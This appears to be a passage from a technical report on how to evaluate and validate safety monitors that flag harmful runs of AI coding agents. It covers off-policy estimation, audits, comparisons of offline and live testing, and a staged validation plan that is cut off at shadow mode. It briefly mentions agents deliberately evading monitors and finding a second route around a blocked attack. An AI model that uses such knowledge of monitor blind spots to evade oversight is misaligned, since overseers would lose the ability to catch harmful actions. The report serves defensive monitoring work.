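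Selective labels can also make a dangerous category look safe. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) models a decision-maker who is biased against one group and produces labels only for the people they accept. In the paper's basic model, the stronger this bias, the more an algorithm trained on the labels favours the group. Similarly, if reviewers let through only the most clearly harmless database commands, the next monitor may learn that database commands are safe.

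### Reweighting the logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new decision rule, or policy, would have done using data logged under an old one. Let *x* be the record of a case, *a* the action taken (such as block or allow), and *y* the outcome, here 1 if harm occurred and 0 if not. The old policy takes action *a* with probability π₀(*a*|*x*), and the new one with probability π(*a*|*x*). If *q*(*x*, *a*) is the average outcome of taking action *a* in case *x*, the new policy's average outcome is:

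*V*(π) = E[ Σₐ π(*a*|*x*) *q*(*x*, *a*) ]

The logs contain actions chosen by the old policy, so multiply and divide each term by π₀(*a*|*x*):

*V*(π) = E[ Σₐ π₀(*a*|*x*) × (π(*a*|*x*) / π₀(*a*|*x*)) × *q*(*x*, *a*) ]

This is an average over the old policy's own actions, with each outcome multiplied by the weight *w* = π(*a*|*x*) / π₀(*a*|*x*). Replacing it with the average over *n* logged cases gives inverse propensity weighting:

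estimate = (1/*n*) Σ *wᵢyᵢ*

If the old policy rarely took an action that the new one would always take, each logged example of that action gets a large weight because it represents many that are missing.

Suppose a monitor blocks 10,000 runs, except that a program picks 1% of them at random and lets them continue in a safe setting with no access to real systems. Of these 100 runs, five do something harmful. Each has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100, so the estimate is that 500 of the 10,000 blocks prevented harm. Its standard error is:

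10,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100) ≈ 220

The 95% range is about 160 to 1,130 harmful blocks. That is narrow enough to show that most of the blocks were false alarms, but too wide to distinguish between monitors that differ by a few dozen attacks. To halve the standard error, the company would have to release four times as many runs.

The company has even less data for testing a particular replacement. If a new monitor would allow 4,000 of the blocked runs, about 40 of them will be among the released runs. If one of those 40 was harmful, the company would estimate that the new monitor would let through 100 harmful runs, with a 95% range from about 3 to 530.

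#### Two refinements

The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases:

estimate = Σ *wᵢyᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

If 110 runs happened to be released instead of 100, and five were harmful, ordinary weighting would still give an estimate of 500 harmful runs. Self-normalising would give 10,000 × 5/110, or about 455, because it corrects for the unusually large sample. It also introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the data grow.

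The doubly robust estimator also uses a model, *m*(*x*, *a*), that predicts the outcome of each action. It averages the model's predictions for the new policy, then uses the logged outcomes to correct them:

estimate = (1/*n*) Σ [ Σₐ π(*a*|*xᵢ*) *m*(*xᵢ*, *a*) + *wᵢ*(*yᵢ* − *m*(*xᵢ*, *aᵢ*)) ]

Suppose the model predicts 400 harmful runs among all 10,000 and 4.6 among the 100 released. Five of those 100 were actually harmful, so the estimate is 400 + 100 × (5 − 4.6) = 440. It is below 500 because the released runs happened to look riskier than average. The method gets its name because the estimate is right on average, at least in large samples, if either the model or the recorded probabilities are correct.

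Even a good model helps little when outcomes are rare and hard to predict. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, found this with advertising clicks, which occur about once in 1,000 displays and are probably still more common than sabotage. Knowing that one display is slightly more likely than another to get a click hardly helps predict which will get one.

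### Why a fixed threshold breaks the method

Reweighting works only if the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one might take. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, state this overlap condition, which they call common support. For every case *x* and action *a*:

if π(*a*|*x*) > 0, then π₀(*a*|*x*) > 0

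A monitor with a fixed threshold violates this requirement because it always blocks runs that score above the threshold, so the probability of allowing them is zero. If a new monitor would allow such a run, the weight would be 1/0, which is undefined.

If the new monitor would allow a run that the old one blocked, a program that computes the estimate won't report an error, because the logs contain no such run with the action "allow". Each logged action has a weight of 1 if the two monitors agree and 0 if they disagree, so the total leaves out any harm in the cases where they disagree. A new monitor that reversed every one of the old monitor's decisions would therefore get an estimate of zero harm.

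Neither refinement solves this, because the self-normalised estimator treats cases of disagreement as if they resembled cases of agreement, and the doubly robust estimator relies entirely on the model's predictions for them. The developer has to introduce randomness before collecting the data and record the probability of each action at the time. These probabilities can vary between cases. For example, a program could release runs more often if they score just above the threshold, as long as the developer uses the matching weights and compares only monitors that differ in that range.

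### Auditing runs that raised no alarm

Releasing blocked runs can't reveal attacks that the monitor missed. To find those, people have to read a random sample of the unflagged runs. If they audit 3,000 and find no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.1%, because (1 − 0.001)^3,000 is about 5%. There could still be about 100 misses in every 100,000 unflagged runs.

At the company with 20 harmful runs among 100,000, even a monitor that missed all 20 would pass this audit 55% of the time. To bound the misses at six in 100,000, the number monitor A missed in the earlier example, auditors would have to read about 50,000 runs without finding a miss. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every attack they read. If they recognise only half, this audit's upper bound doubles to about 200 misses.

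Auditing the most suspicious unflagged runs should find more attacks if the score is informative, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose auditors read the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged runs and a random 2,000 of the remaining 99,000, and again find nothing. They have cleared the first group, but about 150 missed attacks could remain among the 99,000. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers' usual practice of favouring the most suspicious claims can teach a model the wrong characteristics of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted fraud risk. In audits, this would find more attacks than uniform sampling if the predictions are good, and the developer could still reweight the results. But auditors will almost never see an unfamiliar kind of attack if the monitor gives it a score near zero,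 so every run needs a reasonable minimum chance of selection.

### Long runs and hidden reasons

When a monitor makes many decisions in one run, the weight of the run is the product of the weights at each step. Suppose the old system intervened at random half the time at each of ten steps, and the new monitor follows a fixed rule. Only one run in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, will match the new rule at every step, and that run will have a weight of 1,024. A log of 10,000 runs would contain about ten matching runs, and the rest would have zero weight. A developer can avoid this by randomising one decision per run, as prefix branching does in environments that a program can replay.

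Logs can also mislead when people act on information that the logs don't contain. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 alarms about data exports and know from a chat that managers authorised 500 of them. They release those 500, five of which turn out to be harmful, and block the rest, 150 of which would have been harmful. A developer who can't see the chat might assume that each export had a 50% chance of release, and so count each harmful release twice. The developer would then estimate that releasing everything would result in ten harmful exports, when the true number is 155. This problem is called hidden confounding. Collecting more data of the same kind won't remove it, but releasing runs at random will, because the choice then doesn't depend on anything the reviewers know.

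### Picking the best of many candidates

A developer who tests many monitors and picks the one with the best score will tend to pick one whose score was inflated by luck. Suppose 20 monitors each have a true detection rate of 70%, and the developer tests each on a different random sample of 100 attacks. Each result has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will be about 79% on average. The winner will still detect only about 70% of attacks in deployment. When scores are estimated from reweighted logs, the estimates are usually noisiest for the monitors that differ most from the old one, so these monitors are the most likely to score highest by luck. Testing the winner again on fresh cases gives an unbiased estimate, provided the developer doesn't use that result to choose another winner.

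Comparing candidates on the same cases reduces the noise. For two policies, the variance of the estimated difference is:

variance of new + variance of old − 2 × covariance

When the estimates for the old and new policies use the same data, a lucky sample often raises both, so their covariance is positive. *Δ-OPE* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) uses this to estimate the difference between two policies directly. The estimate of the difference can be more precise than an estimate for the new policy alone, if twice the covariance exceeds the variance of the estimate for the old policy.

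Konishi and colleagues found that this effect can make off-policy evaluation better than an A/B test, which assigns users at random to one of two systems. They simulated video recommendations using records of how much 1,411 users watched of each of 3,327 videos, so they knew which algorithm was better. When the two algorithms were similar, comparing the group averages from the A/B test picked the worse one in 27% of trials. Reweighting the logs of just one algorithm picked the worse one in 9%, although its estimates of the other algorithm were less precise. When the algorithms differed greatly, the weights became very large and this advantage could disappear. The algorithms chose videos at random with known probabilities, so the simulation had the overlap that a fixed alarm threshold lacks.

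The same idea can make a live test more efficient. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, notes that cases where both policies choose the same action add noise but no information about the difference between them. Suppose two monitors disagree on 1,000 of 100,000 runs and agents complete about half their tasks. An ordinary A/B test with 50,000 runs in each group estimates the difference in completion rates with a standard error of about 0.32 percentage points. If the company randomises only the 1,000 disagreements and multiplies the measured effect by 1%, their share of all runs, the standard error falls to about 0.03 points. Jeunen proved that using the overlap never increases the variance if the estimator uses the best baseline, and tested the method in simulations.

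### How well estimates have matched live tests

The most direct way to check a prediction from logged data is to compare it with the result of a live test. Gilotte and colleagues did this for 39 A/B tests of an advertising company's product recommendations, with a few hundred billion recommendations in total. They had to discard the uncapped estimators because the uncertainty ranges were too wide to support any decision. Capping the weights reduces the variance but adds bias, and no cap worked well. In one test, the cap had to be below 100 to keep the variance acceptable, but above 10²³ to guarantee low bias.

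With a cap of 100, the predicted improvements had a correlation of −0.15 with those measured in live tests. Self-normalising the capped weights raised it to 0.24, and normalising them separately for each context raised it to 0.49. The best method missed 16% of real improvements, compared with 64% for simple capping, but only 56% of the improvements it predicted appeared in live tests. These estimates were useful for deciding what to test next, but too unreliable to replace the tests.

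Jeunen and Ustimenko also ran live tests on a short-video platform. They trained a recommendation policy to maximise a cautious estimate of its improvement over the existing one. In a 14-day test with 14.8 million users, the reward it was trained for rose by between 0.14% and 0.32%. This shows that the estimates can help train a better policy, but not how closely they predict the size of a live gain.

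*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) reports better results with a partly live method. Each user saw the results of one ranking system while another ranked the same search in the background. Across 30 comparisons, the main measure had a correlation of 0.65 with later A/B tests, although one of its components had a correlation of −0.29. Most of the failures arose because both systems used the same live data on user behaviour, so one could benefit from clicks on the other's results. A new monitor that runs silently beside the old one would have a similar problem, because it would score transcripts that the old monitor's interventions had already changed.

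Some companies skip off-policy estimates. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, argue that the trade-off between bias and variance limits the use of these estimates at scale. They used a randomised live experiment at the retailer OTTO instead.

All this evidence comes from recommendations and search, where companies can randomise freely and observe huge numbers of clicks or bookings. Estimates for a safety monitor would probably be less accurate, because harm is much rarer and nobody wants to allow the actions that would be most informative.

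### Randomising when an action may be dangerous

Some randomisation adds no danger. Random audits only take reviewers' time and require access to private transcripts. A company can also add caution at random, for example by pausing a random half of the runs that only the new monitor flags, until a person has checked them. Some work won't get completed as a result, but this is safe as long as pausing a run can't cause damage.

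Releasing blocked actions needs more care. For payment fraud, *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes letting a control group of transactions through, with priority given to those with a low expected cost or an uncertain prediction. An AI company could release only reversible actions, or let the agent continue in a copy of the system with no real data. But an agent that recognises the copy may behave differently there, and the estimate might then not apply to the real system.

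A company can also randomise the information that reviewers receive and leave every decision to them. D'Amour explains how a framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues lets the company learn from this experiment even though the outcomes of blocked cases remain unknown. Suppose a company splits 20,000 alarms at random into two equal groups, and reviewers see the old monitor's assessment in one group and the new monitor's in the other.

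| Invented example, 10,000 alarms in each group | Old monitor's assessment | New monitor's assessment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs that reviewers block | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| Harmful runs that reviewers release | 70 | 40 |

Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of harmful runs. If reviewers with the new assessment release 30 fewer harmful runs, they must block about 30 more. The other 470 or so extra blocks are false alarms. The company learns this without releasing any run that a reviewer wanted to block, but it needs to find out which released runs were harmful.

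If a company can't randomise at all, it can ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment determined whether anyone could observe their recovery. It evaluates patients with certain outcomes separately from the rest, using ordinary accuracy measures for the first group and expert guesses for the second. Security experts could judge blocked commands the same way, although they might share the monitor's blind spots.

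Some actions are too dangerous to allow even once, such as deleting backups or copying a model's weights to an outside server. If the action is also unsafe to test in a copy of the system, the company can give only a range for the harm from a monitor that would allow it, from no harm to harm in every such case.

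## How often offline gains survive live tests

Few companies have published live comparisons of safety monitors. Recommender systems, which choose the products, articles or videos a website shows each visitor, have a much longer record of live tests because clicks are plentiful and a bad recommendation does little harm. Better offline scores for these systems often go with better live results, but how closely depends on what the offline test measures and how much the competing systems differ.

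An offline test of a recommender hides part of a log of past behaviour and checks whether the system recommends what people went on to click or buy. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) calls this the dominant method in research, partly because others can repeat an experiment on the same data. Companies use it mainly to choose which few systems to test live, according to *Recommender Systems* (2023).

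### Two kinds of live test

An A/B test gives each system to a separate random group of users. Interleaving shows each user a single list that merges both systems' results, and credits each choice to the system that contributed the item. Interleaving needs far less traffic because every user chooses directly between the two systems, but it can miss effects that only appear after someone has used one system for weeks.

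Live test results can also be wrong. *Recommender Systems* reports that companies commonly run an A/B test until they find a statistically significant difference or run out of time. If an analyst checks the results at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first *p*-value below 0.05, the chance of declaring a winner between two identical systems is about 19%, not 5%. Unless the analyst corrects for the repeated checks, some apparent reversals of offline gains may be errors in the live test.

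### Logs that favour the wrong system

In *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch*, Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014) found that recommending the most popular stories on the Swiss news site was the best strategy offline and the worst one live. Recommenders that built a profile of each reader during the visit raised the click-through rate (the share of recommendations that people click) by up to 35% and made visits 2.5 times as long.

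A popular story has many recorded clicks partly because the site displayed it prominently. A system that recommends it matches the log well, but many readers have already seen it or would have found it anyway. Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023), in *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*, tried to correct for this. They ran five versions of a recommender on each of five commercial sites: a liquor shop, a pet store, a fashion shop, a wholesale supplier and a video service. Over 18 days they measured how often users opened a recommended item within ten minutes.

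The usual offline measure was recall, the share of a person's chosen items that appeared in the recommended list. The researchers changed this test so that the system could use only what a person had done before the choice it was predicting, and popular items earned less credit. In the best version, they multiplied the credit for an item by its popularity raised to the power −0.3, so an item 100 times as popular as another earned about a quarter as much.

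Ordinary recall picked the live winner in 9 of 70 cases (12.86%), less than the 20% expected from choosing one of five at random. The corrected measure picked it in 24 (34.29%). The 70 cases come from testing 14 recommendation-list lengths on each of five sites, so each site's live result is counted 14 times. Because the cases aren't independent, the experiment can't show that ordinary recall is worse than chance. Kasalický and colleagues also chose the best correction using the same five sites on which they reported its success, which probably makes it look better than it would on a new site.

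#### Filling in the missing answers

Another way to study gaps in a log is to compare it with much fuller data on what people like. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) ranked many versions of standard recommenders twice, first on ordinary logs and then on the fuller data. For films, the fuller data came from 51 users of the website MovieLens, who had judged a large pool of recommendations. For short videos, it came from KuaiRec, the nearly complete viewing records also used in the previous section's simulated A/B tests.

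The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. On MovieLens, the highest value was 0.43, so the two rankings put roughly 71% of pairs in the same order. For the target the researchers considered most practical, finding ten films that people very much wanted to watch, the highest value was 0.29, or about 64% of pairs. The system that did best on this target came 40th out of 97 in the log-based test whose ranking matched it most closely.

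On KuaiRec, every version of the log-based test had a negative τ, from −0.17 to −0.59. A developer who chose whichever of two systems scored better on the logs would usually have chosen the one that did worse on the fuller data. Changing how many items the systems had to rank, or what counted as a successful recommendation, didn't solve the problem.

Parajuli and colleagues ran no system live, so their results show only disagreements between two offline tests. Some of the KuaiRec reversal may also come from the experimental set-up. They treated the share of a video watched as a rating, and the systems designed for ratings did especially badly on the logs. They also split the MovieLens data by time, but not the KuaiRec data. They did not separate these causes, but the contrast between the two data sets is a good reason not to assume that a test design validated in one setting will work in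 another.

### What the offline score counts

An offline test can also use the wrong measure of success. This problem, called proxy mismatch, occurs when the system gets better at what the test measures but the company wants something else. The largest comparison comes from Amazon's search engine. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used interleaving to compare 114 pairs of ranking models across billions of searches. The live winner was the model whose results led to more units purchased.

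The researchers then scored the models offline with 36 measures, using about two million searches replayed soon after shoppers made them. Some measures used expected utility, which averages the value of the top *k* products. Others used normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more credit for putting a valuable product near the top. NDCG divides the value of the product in position *j* by log₂(1 + *j*), so a purchase in third place counts half as much as one in first place. It then adds up these values and divides the total by the highest score possible for that search.

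The value of a product could be whether the shopper bought it, how many units they bought, or an estimated probability of purchase that corrected for the product's position on the page. The percentages in the study correspond to these counts:

| Offline measure | Picked the live winner, all 114 pairs | Picked the live winner, 101 pairs with a clear live difference |
|---|---:|---:|
| NDCG, top 10, actual purchases | 107 (94%) | 98 (97%) |
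| Expected utility, top 10, whether the shopper bought it | 105 (92%) | 98 (97%) |
| NDCG, top 10, estimated purchase probability (linear) | 83 (73%) | 78 (77%) |
| Expected utility, top 20, estimated purchase probability (unrounded) | 71 (62%) | 67 (66%) |

Switching from expected utility to NDCG made little difference when both were calculated from actual purchases. Replacing actual purchases with estimated probabilities raised the number of clear reversals under NDCG from 3 to 23 out of 101. One possible reason is that the live test counted what particular shoppers bought, while the estimated probabilities describe how shoppers behave on average.

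The less accurate labels produced statistically significant differences about as often as the more accurate ones. At least 99.1% of all possible pairs of models differed significantly on NDCG based on estimated probabilities, compared with about 99.0% on NDCG based on purchases. With millions of searches, an offline test can show with near certainty that one system scores higher than another, even if that system will sell less.

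The 97% figure is probably close to the best an offline test can achieve. The replayed searches were recent, and the labels recorded almost exactly what the live test counted. The researchers also identified the best measures from the same pairs they reported results on. Those pairs involved only 113 models, so many models appeared more than once. For the 13 pairs without a clear live difference, the best measure agreed with the live result in 9, but some of those live results may have been wrong.

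#### More clicks, fewer purchases per click

Even in live tests, which version performs best can depend on the measure of success. At the German retailer OTTO, Wilm and Normann trained one recommender that could trade predicted clicks against predicted orders. They randomly split users into five groups and gave each group a different balance between the two. The two-week experiment covered about 26.5 million displays of recommendations.

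Wilm and Normann's main offline measure was Recall@20, here the share of clicked products that the system had placed among its top 20. A 1% increase in Recall@20 went with a 0.9% increase in the click-through rate and a 0.2% fall in the conversion rate, the share of clicks that led to an order. Combined, the two changes give about 0.7% more orders per impression. A higher offline score was therefore worse for a team that counted orders per click, but better for a company that wanted to sell more. Wilm and Normann found that moving along the trade-off towards clicks did sell more units.

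The experiment also tested an offline measure for orders, the share of clicked products in the top 20 that the customer went on to order. Higher scores on this measure predicted higher conversion, as intended, but the estimate was much less certain than the one for clicks because orders are rare. The experiment had millions of impressions but only five settings of one model. All five lay along a single trade-off, so the results can't show whether the same relationships would hold for a differently designed recommender.

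Data Science Central's *Surprise* describes a model at Booking.com, an online travel agent, that was optimized for clicks. It learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a customer was viewing. Customers clicked on them, presumably to compare them, but the number of similar choices overwhelmed them and bookings fell.

### Small gains over a good system

The hotel example comes from *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a wider account by Booking.com researchers Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez. They compared relative gains in offline scores with relative gains in a business measure, such as the share of visitors who book, measured in randomised live tests. The offline scores were AUROC for classifiers and mean reciprocal rank for ranking models. Mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct result, so a first correct result in fourth place scores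 0.25.

The correlation between offline and live gains was −0.1 across 23 comparisons involving 46 models, although Data Science Central also gives 46 as the number of comparisons. With only 23 comparisons, the 90% range for the correlation runs from roughly −0.4 to +0.3. This rules out a strong positive link but not a modest one, and noise in the live results would have made any real link look weaker.

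The correlation also doesn't show how often a better offline score led to a worse business result. If every upgrade had raised bookings by 1%, whatever its offline gain, the correlation would be about zero even though no upgrade did harm. The finding suggests that the size of an offline gain is a poor predictor of the size of the live gain. It is weaker evidence that offline gains are useless.

Bernardi and colleagues offer four explanations. One is over-optimisation of a proxy, as with the similar hotels. Another, which they call an uncanny valley effect, is that very accurate predictions can unsettle customers. The other two concern saturation, where a system is already so good that further improvements can help little.

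Value saturation occurs when a better model has almost no business value left to add. Segment saturation occurs when the old and new models agree on nearly everyone, so the upgrade changes what few people see. Motohashi's slides explaining the paper, *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (2019), give an example. The old model is right for 80% of users. The new one corrects half of the old model's errors but makes new errors for 5% of users. It is right for 85%, but the models disagree on only 15%, and the new model is wrong in a third of those cases. Even a live test limited to the disagreements then has fewer people to study.

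A more accurate model can also be slower, and offline accuracy doesn't measure that delay. In a separate Booking.com experiment, increasing page response time by about 30% lowered the conversion rate by about 0.5%. Such a delay could cancel out the benefit of a more accurate model.

#### Why some studies find a strong link

Every Booking.com comparison started with a model that had already proved valuable in a live test. In contrast, *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020) compared recommenders ranging from one that chose at random to an "oracle" that knew each user's true preferences. It tested up to eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. In all six, better offline scores went with higher ratings from simulated users.

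Offline gains mattered less among the best recommenders. Two of them predicted ratings more accurately than a third, LLORMA, but users liked all three systems' recommendations about equally. Predicting every rating accurately is harder than finding a few items that a user will like, and LLORMA was already good enough at finding such items. Krauth and colleagues conclude that small improvements in offline scores may not be worth pursuing once systems are this good.

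An invented example shows how much the range of systems matters. Suppose a system's live value is its offline score plus the effect of everything the test leaves out, and that these two parts are independent and normally distributed. The omitted effects have a standard deviation of 1. If the offline scores have a standard deviation of *s*, then:

correlation = *s* / √(*s*² + 1)

chance of picking the better of two systems = ½ + arctan(*s*) / π

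| Invented example | Spread of offline scores, *s* | Correlation | Chance of picking the better system |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Systems from poor to excellent | 3 | 0.95 | 90% |
| Finalists with similar scores | 0.3 | 0.29 | 59% |

In both rows, raising the offline score by one point raises live value by one point on average. But the finalists' offline scores are so close that effects the offline test omits usually determine which finalist is better. Companies test mainly finalists live, because they have already used offline scores to remove the weaker candidates. A weak correlation among finalists can therefore occur even when the offline test was good at identifying weaker candidates.

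### When errors build up

A recommender also changes its own future data. In one simulation by Krauth and colleagues, users grew fonder of topics they saw often but became bored if they saw a topic too many times in a short period. A system that recommended the most popular items had nearly the same offline score as one that chose at random, but users gave it much better ratings because its recommendations gradually changed their tastes. When the researchers held tastes fixed, this advantage disappeared.

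At first, another system, AutoRec, did barely better than random, but it quickly matched the best systems after retraining on responses to its own recommendations, which its offline score had not predicted. These simulations probably understate the problems with real logs, because the researchers chose the initial ratings at random, which removed the bias that an earlier recommender would have introduced.

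Self-driving research studies a more severe kind of feedback, in which one mistake can put a car in a position its training data never covered. In an open-loop test, the model predicts what to do at each moment of a recorded drive, but the human driver's recorded actions determine what happens next. In a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator, the model controls the car, so its errors affect the situations it faces next.

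In a made-up example, two driving models never correct their position. Each second, one drifts 10 centimetres to the left or right at random, and the other drifts 5 centimetres to the right. In an open-loop test that measures the error over each second, the second model would score better, with half the error. After a minute of closed-loop driving, the first car would typically be about 77 centimetres off course, because many of its errors cancel out. The second car would be 3 metres off course, probably in another lane.

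Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with the same offline prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove in a simulator. Offline results predicted driving quality considerably better when the researchers chose more suitable validation data and error measures, so part of the problem was the particular test rather than offline testing itself.

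*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports a sharper conflict between open-loop and closed-loop results. The open-loop task was to predict the path a human driver would take. The model that did best received the centre line of the road ahead but no information about other vehicles. Drivers usually follow the lane, so the model could predict their paths well without knowing how to avoid a collision. In closed-loop simulation, simple rules were more valuable, and the researchers concluded that the two tasks were fundamentally misaligned.

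Newer benchmarks are designed to test recovery from errors without a full simulation. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) adds artificial views to recorded drives, showing what the car would see from a slightly different position or at a different speed. The test gives more weight to the views closest to where the model would probably have taken the car. Its scores explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results (*R*² = 0.8), compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop method. Both links are strong, but the closed-loop results came from a simulator, not real roads.

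### How common reversals are

The rate at which offline gains survive live tests varies. Among Amazon's clear live differences, 3% were reversals under the best measures and 34% under the worst. At Swissinfo, the order of the strategies changed completely. Booking.com's published correlation doesn't show how many reversals occurred. The methods for correcting logs in the previous section, such as those Gilotte and colleagues tested, also had mixed results.

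Most of these studies found that at least one reasonable offline measure was positively related to live results. Complete reversals were less common and often had an identifiable cause, such as popular items in the log or a proxy that rewarded the wrong behaviour. But researchers usually identified the cause after seeing the live results. A developer who has only the offline test may not know whether it predicts live results as well as Amazon's best measure or as poorly as its worst.

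Kasalický and colleagues say that comparisons of offline and live results are scarce and usually cover a single data set. The published cases are also a selected sample, which could make reversals seem more or less common than they are. Surprising reversals make more interesting papers than routine successes, but companies also have reasons to publish their successes. *Applying deep learning to Airbnb search* (2019) reports that the gains Airbnb published left out its failed attempts, which outnumbered the successful ones.

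### What carries over to safety monitors

Proxy mismatch is likely to be at least as serious for monitors. Amazon's best labels recorded purchases, which were what the live test counted. The equivalent for a monitor would be confirmed harm, but developers usually have only synthetic attacks, failed tasks or flags from another classifier. Changing the labels reduced Amazon's accuracy much more than changing the formula did, so a developer may gain more from better labels than from a more sophisticated summary score.

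Saturation also occurs in live tests, but for different reasons. A monitor may stop adding value because reviewers have no time for more alarms or because the available interventions can't prevent the remaining failures. Two good monitors may also agree on almost every run, in which case a small difference in their offline scores is weak evidence of which will do better. A large difference on realistic cases is stronger evidence, and a monitor that performs poorly even on easy attacks is probably a poor candidate for deployment.

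The driving results apply most directly to monitors that intervene during a run, like the critic that repeatedly interrupted agents in the experiment described earlier. This kind of accumulated error matters less for a monitor that only reads finished transcripts.

Amazon compared its models using billions of searches. A similar live record is much harder to build for monitors when harm is rare. Suppose a company wants to distinguish a monitor that catches 70% of harmful runs from one that catches 50%. A standard randomised test would need about 90 harmful runs in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Collecting these 180 runs would take nine days at 20 harmful runs a day, but about three and a half years at one a week, even if the company eventually discovered every harmful run.

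Harmful acts can be hard to discover, and nobody may ever notice a successful act of sabotage. Kasalický and colleagues, by contrast, knew within ten minutes whether a recommendation had led to a click. Booking.com also had models whose correct answers arrived late, such as one that predicted whether a guest would write a review after a stay months away. Meanwhile, its developers looked at the distribution of the model's scores, where two smooth, well-separated peaks suggested that the model was distinguishing two groups. This check would reveal little about a monitor for very rare harm, because with 20 harmful runs in 100,000, the second peak would be too small to see.

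A person seeking help with a crime has a strong reason to hide it from a monitor, and some AI agents may too. Recommender studies include changes in taste and attention but almost no deliberate evasion, since shoppers have little reason to hide what they want. If the monitored people or agents adapt, the link between offline and live performance could be weaker than these studies suggest.

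## How to validate a monitor end to end

Serious harm is too rare for a live trial to show whether a new monitor prevents more of it, and tests with artificial attacks can't show how the monitor affects honest work. A developer therefore needs several tests, each covering something the others miss. The eight steps below start with the cheapest and safest, so that the developer can reject most bad monitors before they affect anyone.

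Suppose a company has 400 employees who each give a coding agent five tasks a day, for a total of 2,000 runs. As in the earlier example, 20 runs in 100,000 are harmful, or about two every five days. A monitor scores every command before it executes. An alarm pauses the run, and a reviewer then releases the command, tells the agent to find another way, or stops the run. The current monitor flags 100 runs a day, as many as the reviewers can read, and agents complete 70% of their tasks. The company is considering a new monitor.

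### 1. Name the decision, the outcome and the costs

Before testing, the company writes down its rule for switching monitors. It will adopt the new monitor if reviewers stop more attacks with it and task success falls by no more than 2 percentage points. This limit is the non-inferiority margin, the largest drop in task success the company would accept in return for the expected benefit.

A margin of two points allows the company to lose up to 40 finished tasks a day out of 2,000 runs. If the new monitor raised the share of attacks stopped by 10 points, it would stop one more attack every 25 days, so the company could lose up to 1,000 finished tasks for each extra attack stopped. If preventing the harm its agents could do isn't worth that many tasks, the company needs a smaller margin. It should choose the margin before anyone knows which one would favour the new monitor.

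This step prevents a team from choosing, after the fact, whichever measure makes its new monitor look good. It can't cover problems that nobody anticipated, so the company should also record some outcomes without setting targets for them, such as how long runs take and which tasks employees stop giving to agents.

### 2. Use the offline score as a gate

The company uses the calibration methods described earlier to set each candidate's threshold so that it would flag about 100 runs a day, then counts the test attacks it catches at that threshold. Any candidate that beats the current monitor, or comes within a few points of it, moves on. The company allows this margin because a detection rate measured on a few hundred attacks is uncertain by several points. For the same reason, ranking the candidates that pass would add little.

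The gate measures detection at a threshold the company could use. It removes monitors that miss easy attacks, and those whose high AUROC comes from thresholds that produce more alarms than a review team could handle. The company should also time each candidate, since a monitor that takes ten seconds per command slows every run, including those it never flags. The gate can't test how agents or reviewers will respond to alarms, and its value depends on how realistic the test attacks are.

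### 3. Replay and branch in a sandbox

Next, the company takes recorded runs in which the candidate monitor raises an alarm and uses the branching method described earlier to compare two options. In one, the agent continues undisturbed. In the other, it has to find another way to do the task. Each option needs several repeats because an agent's results vary by chance. Three repeats of each option at 100 alarms would take 600 partial runs.

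Some replays should keep the monitor active to the end, because a single branch can't show what five interruptions in a row would do. Others should include attacks. If the company instructs an agent to steal a dummy file and the monitor blocks the first attempt, the agent may find a second route that the monitor misses. The detection rate would then overstate how much harm the monitor prevents.

Replays measure how an agent responds to an intervention. They can show when an intervention derails a good run and when an agent can easily get around a block. They don't show how employees react, and they exclude any task that depends on an outside service the company can't copy.

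### 4. Run in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the new monitor scores live traffic but its alarms trigger nothing. Suppose the old and new monitors each flag 100 runs a day, with 60 flagged by both. Then each monitor flags 40 runs that the other doesn't. These 80 runs are 4% of the day's total, and they are the only ones where switching monitors would change whether a run is interrupted. Each day, reviewers read ten runs from each group of 40 without knowing which monitor flagged them, which comes to 280 runs over two weeks.

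Shadow mode measures the number of alarms, the delay and the share of false alarms on real traffic. It reveals thresholds that no longer fit, transcript formats that the monitor can't process, and parts of the company whose traffic never reaches it. It is a poor test of detection, because only about six harmful runs would occur in two weeks and the reviewers might not see any of them. It also can't show how agents and employees would react to being interrupted, because the monitor never interrupts them in this mode.

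When the old monitor pauses a run, it changes what the new monitor scores afterward, so the company should compare their scores only up to the old monitor's first alarm. This cutoff counts the new monitor as silent even if it would have raised an alarm slightly later, so runs where it had not yet raised one need to be replayed in a sandbox.

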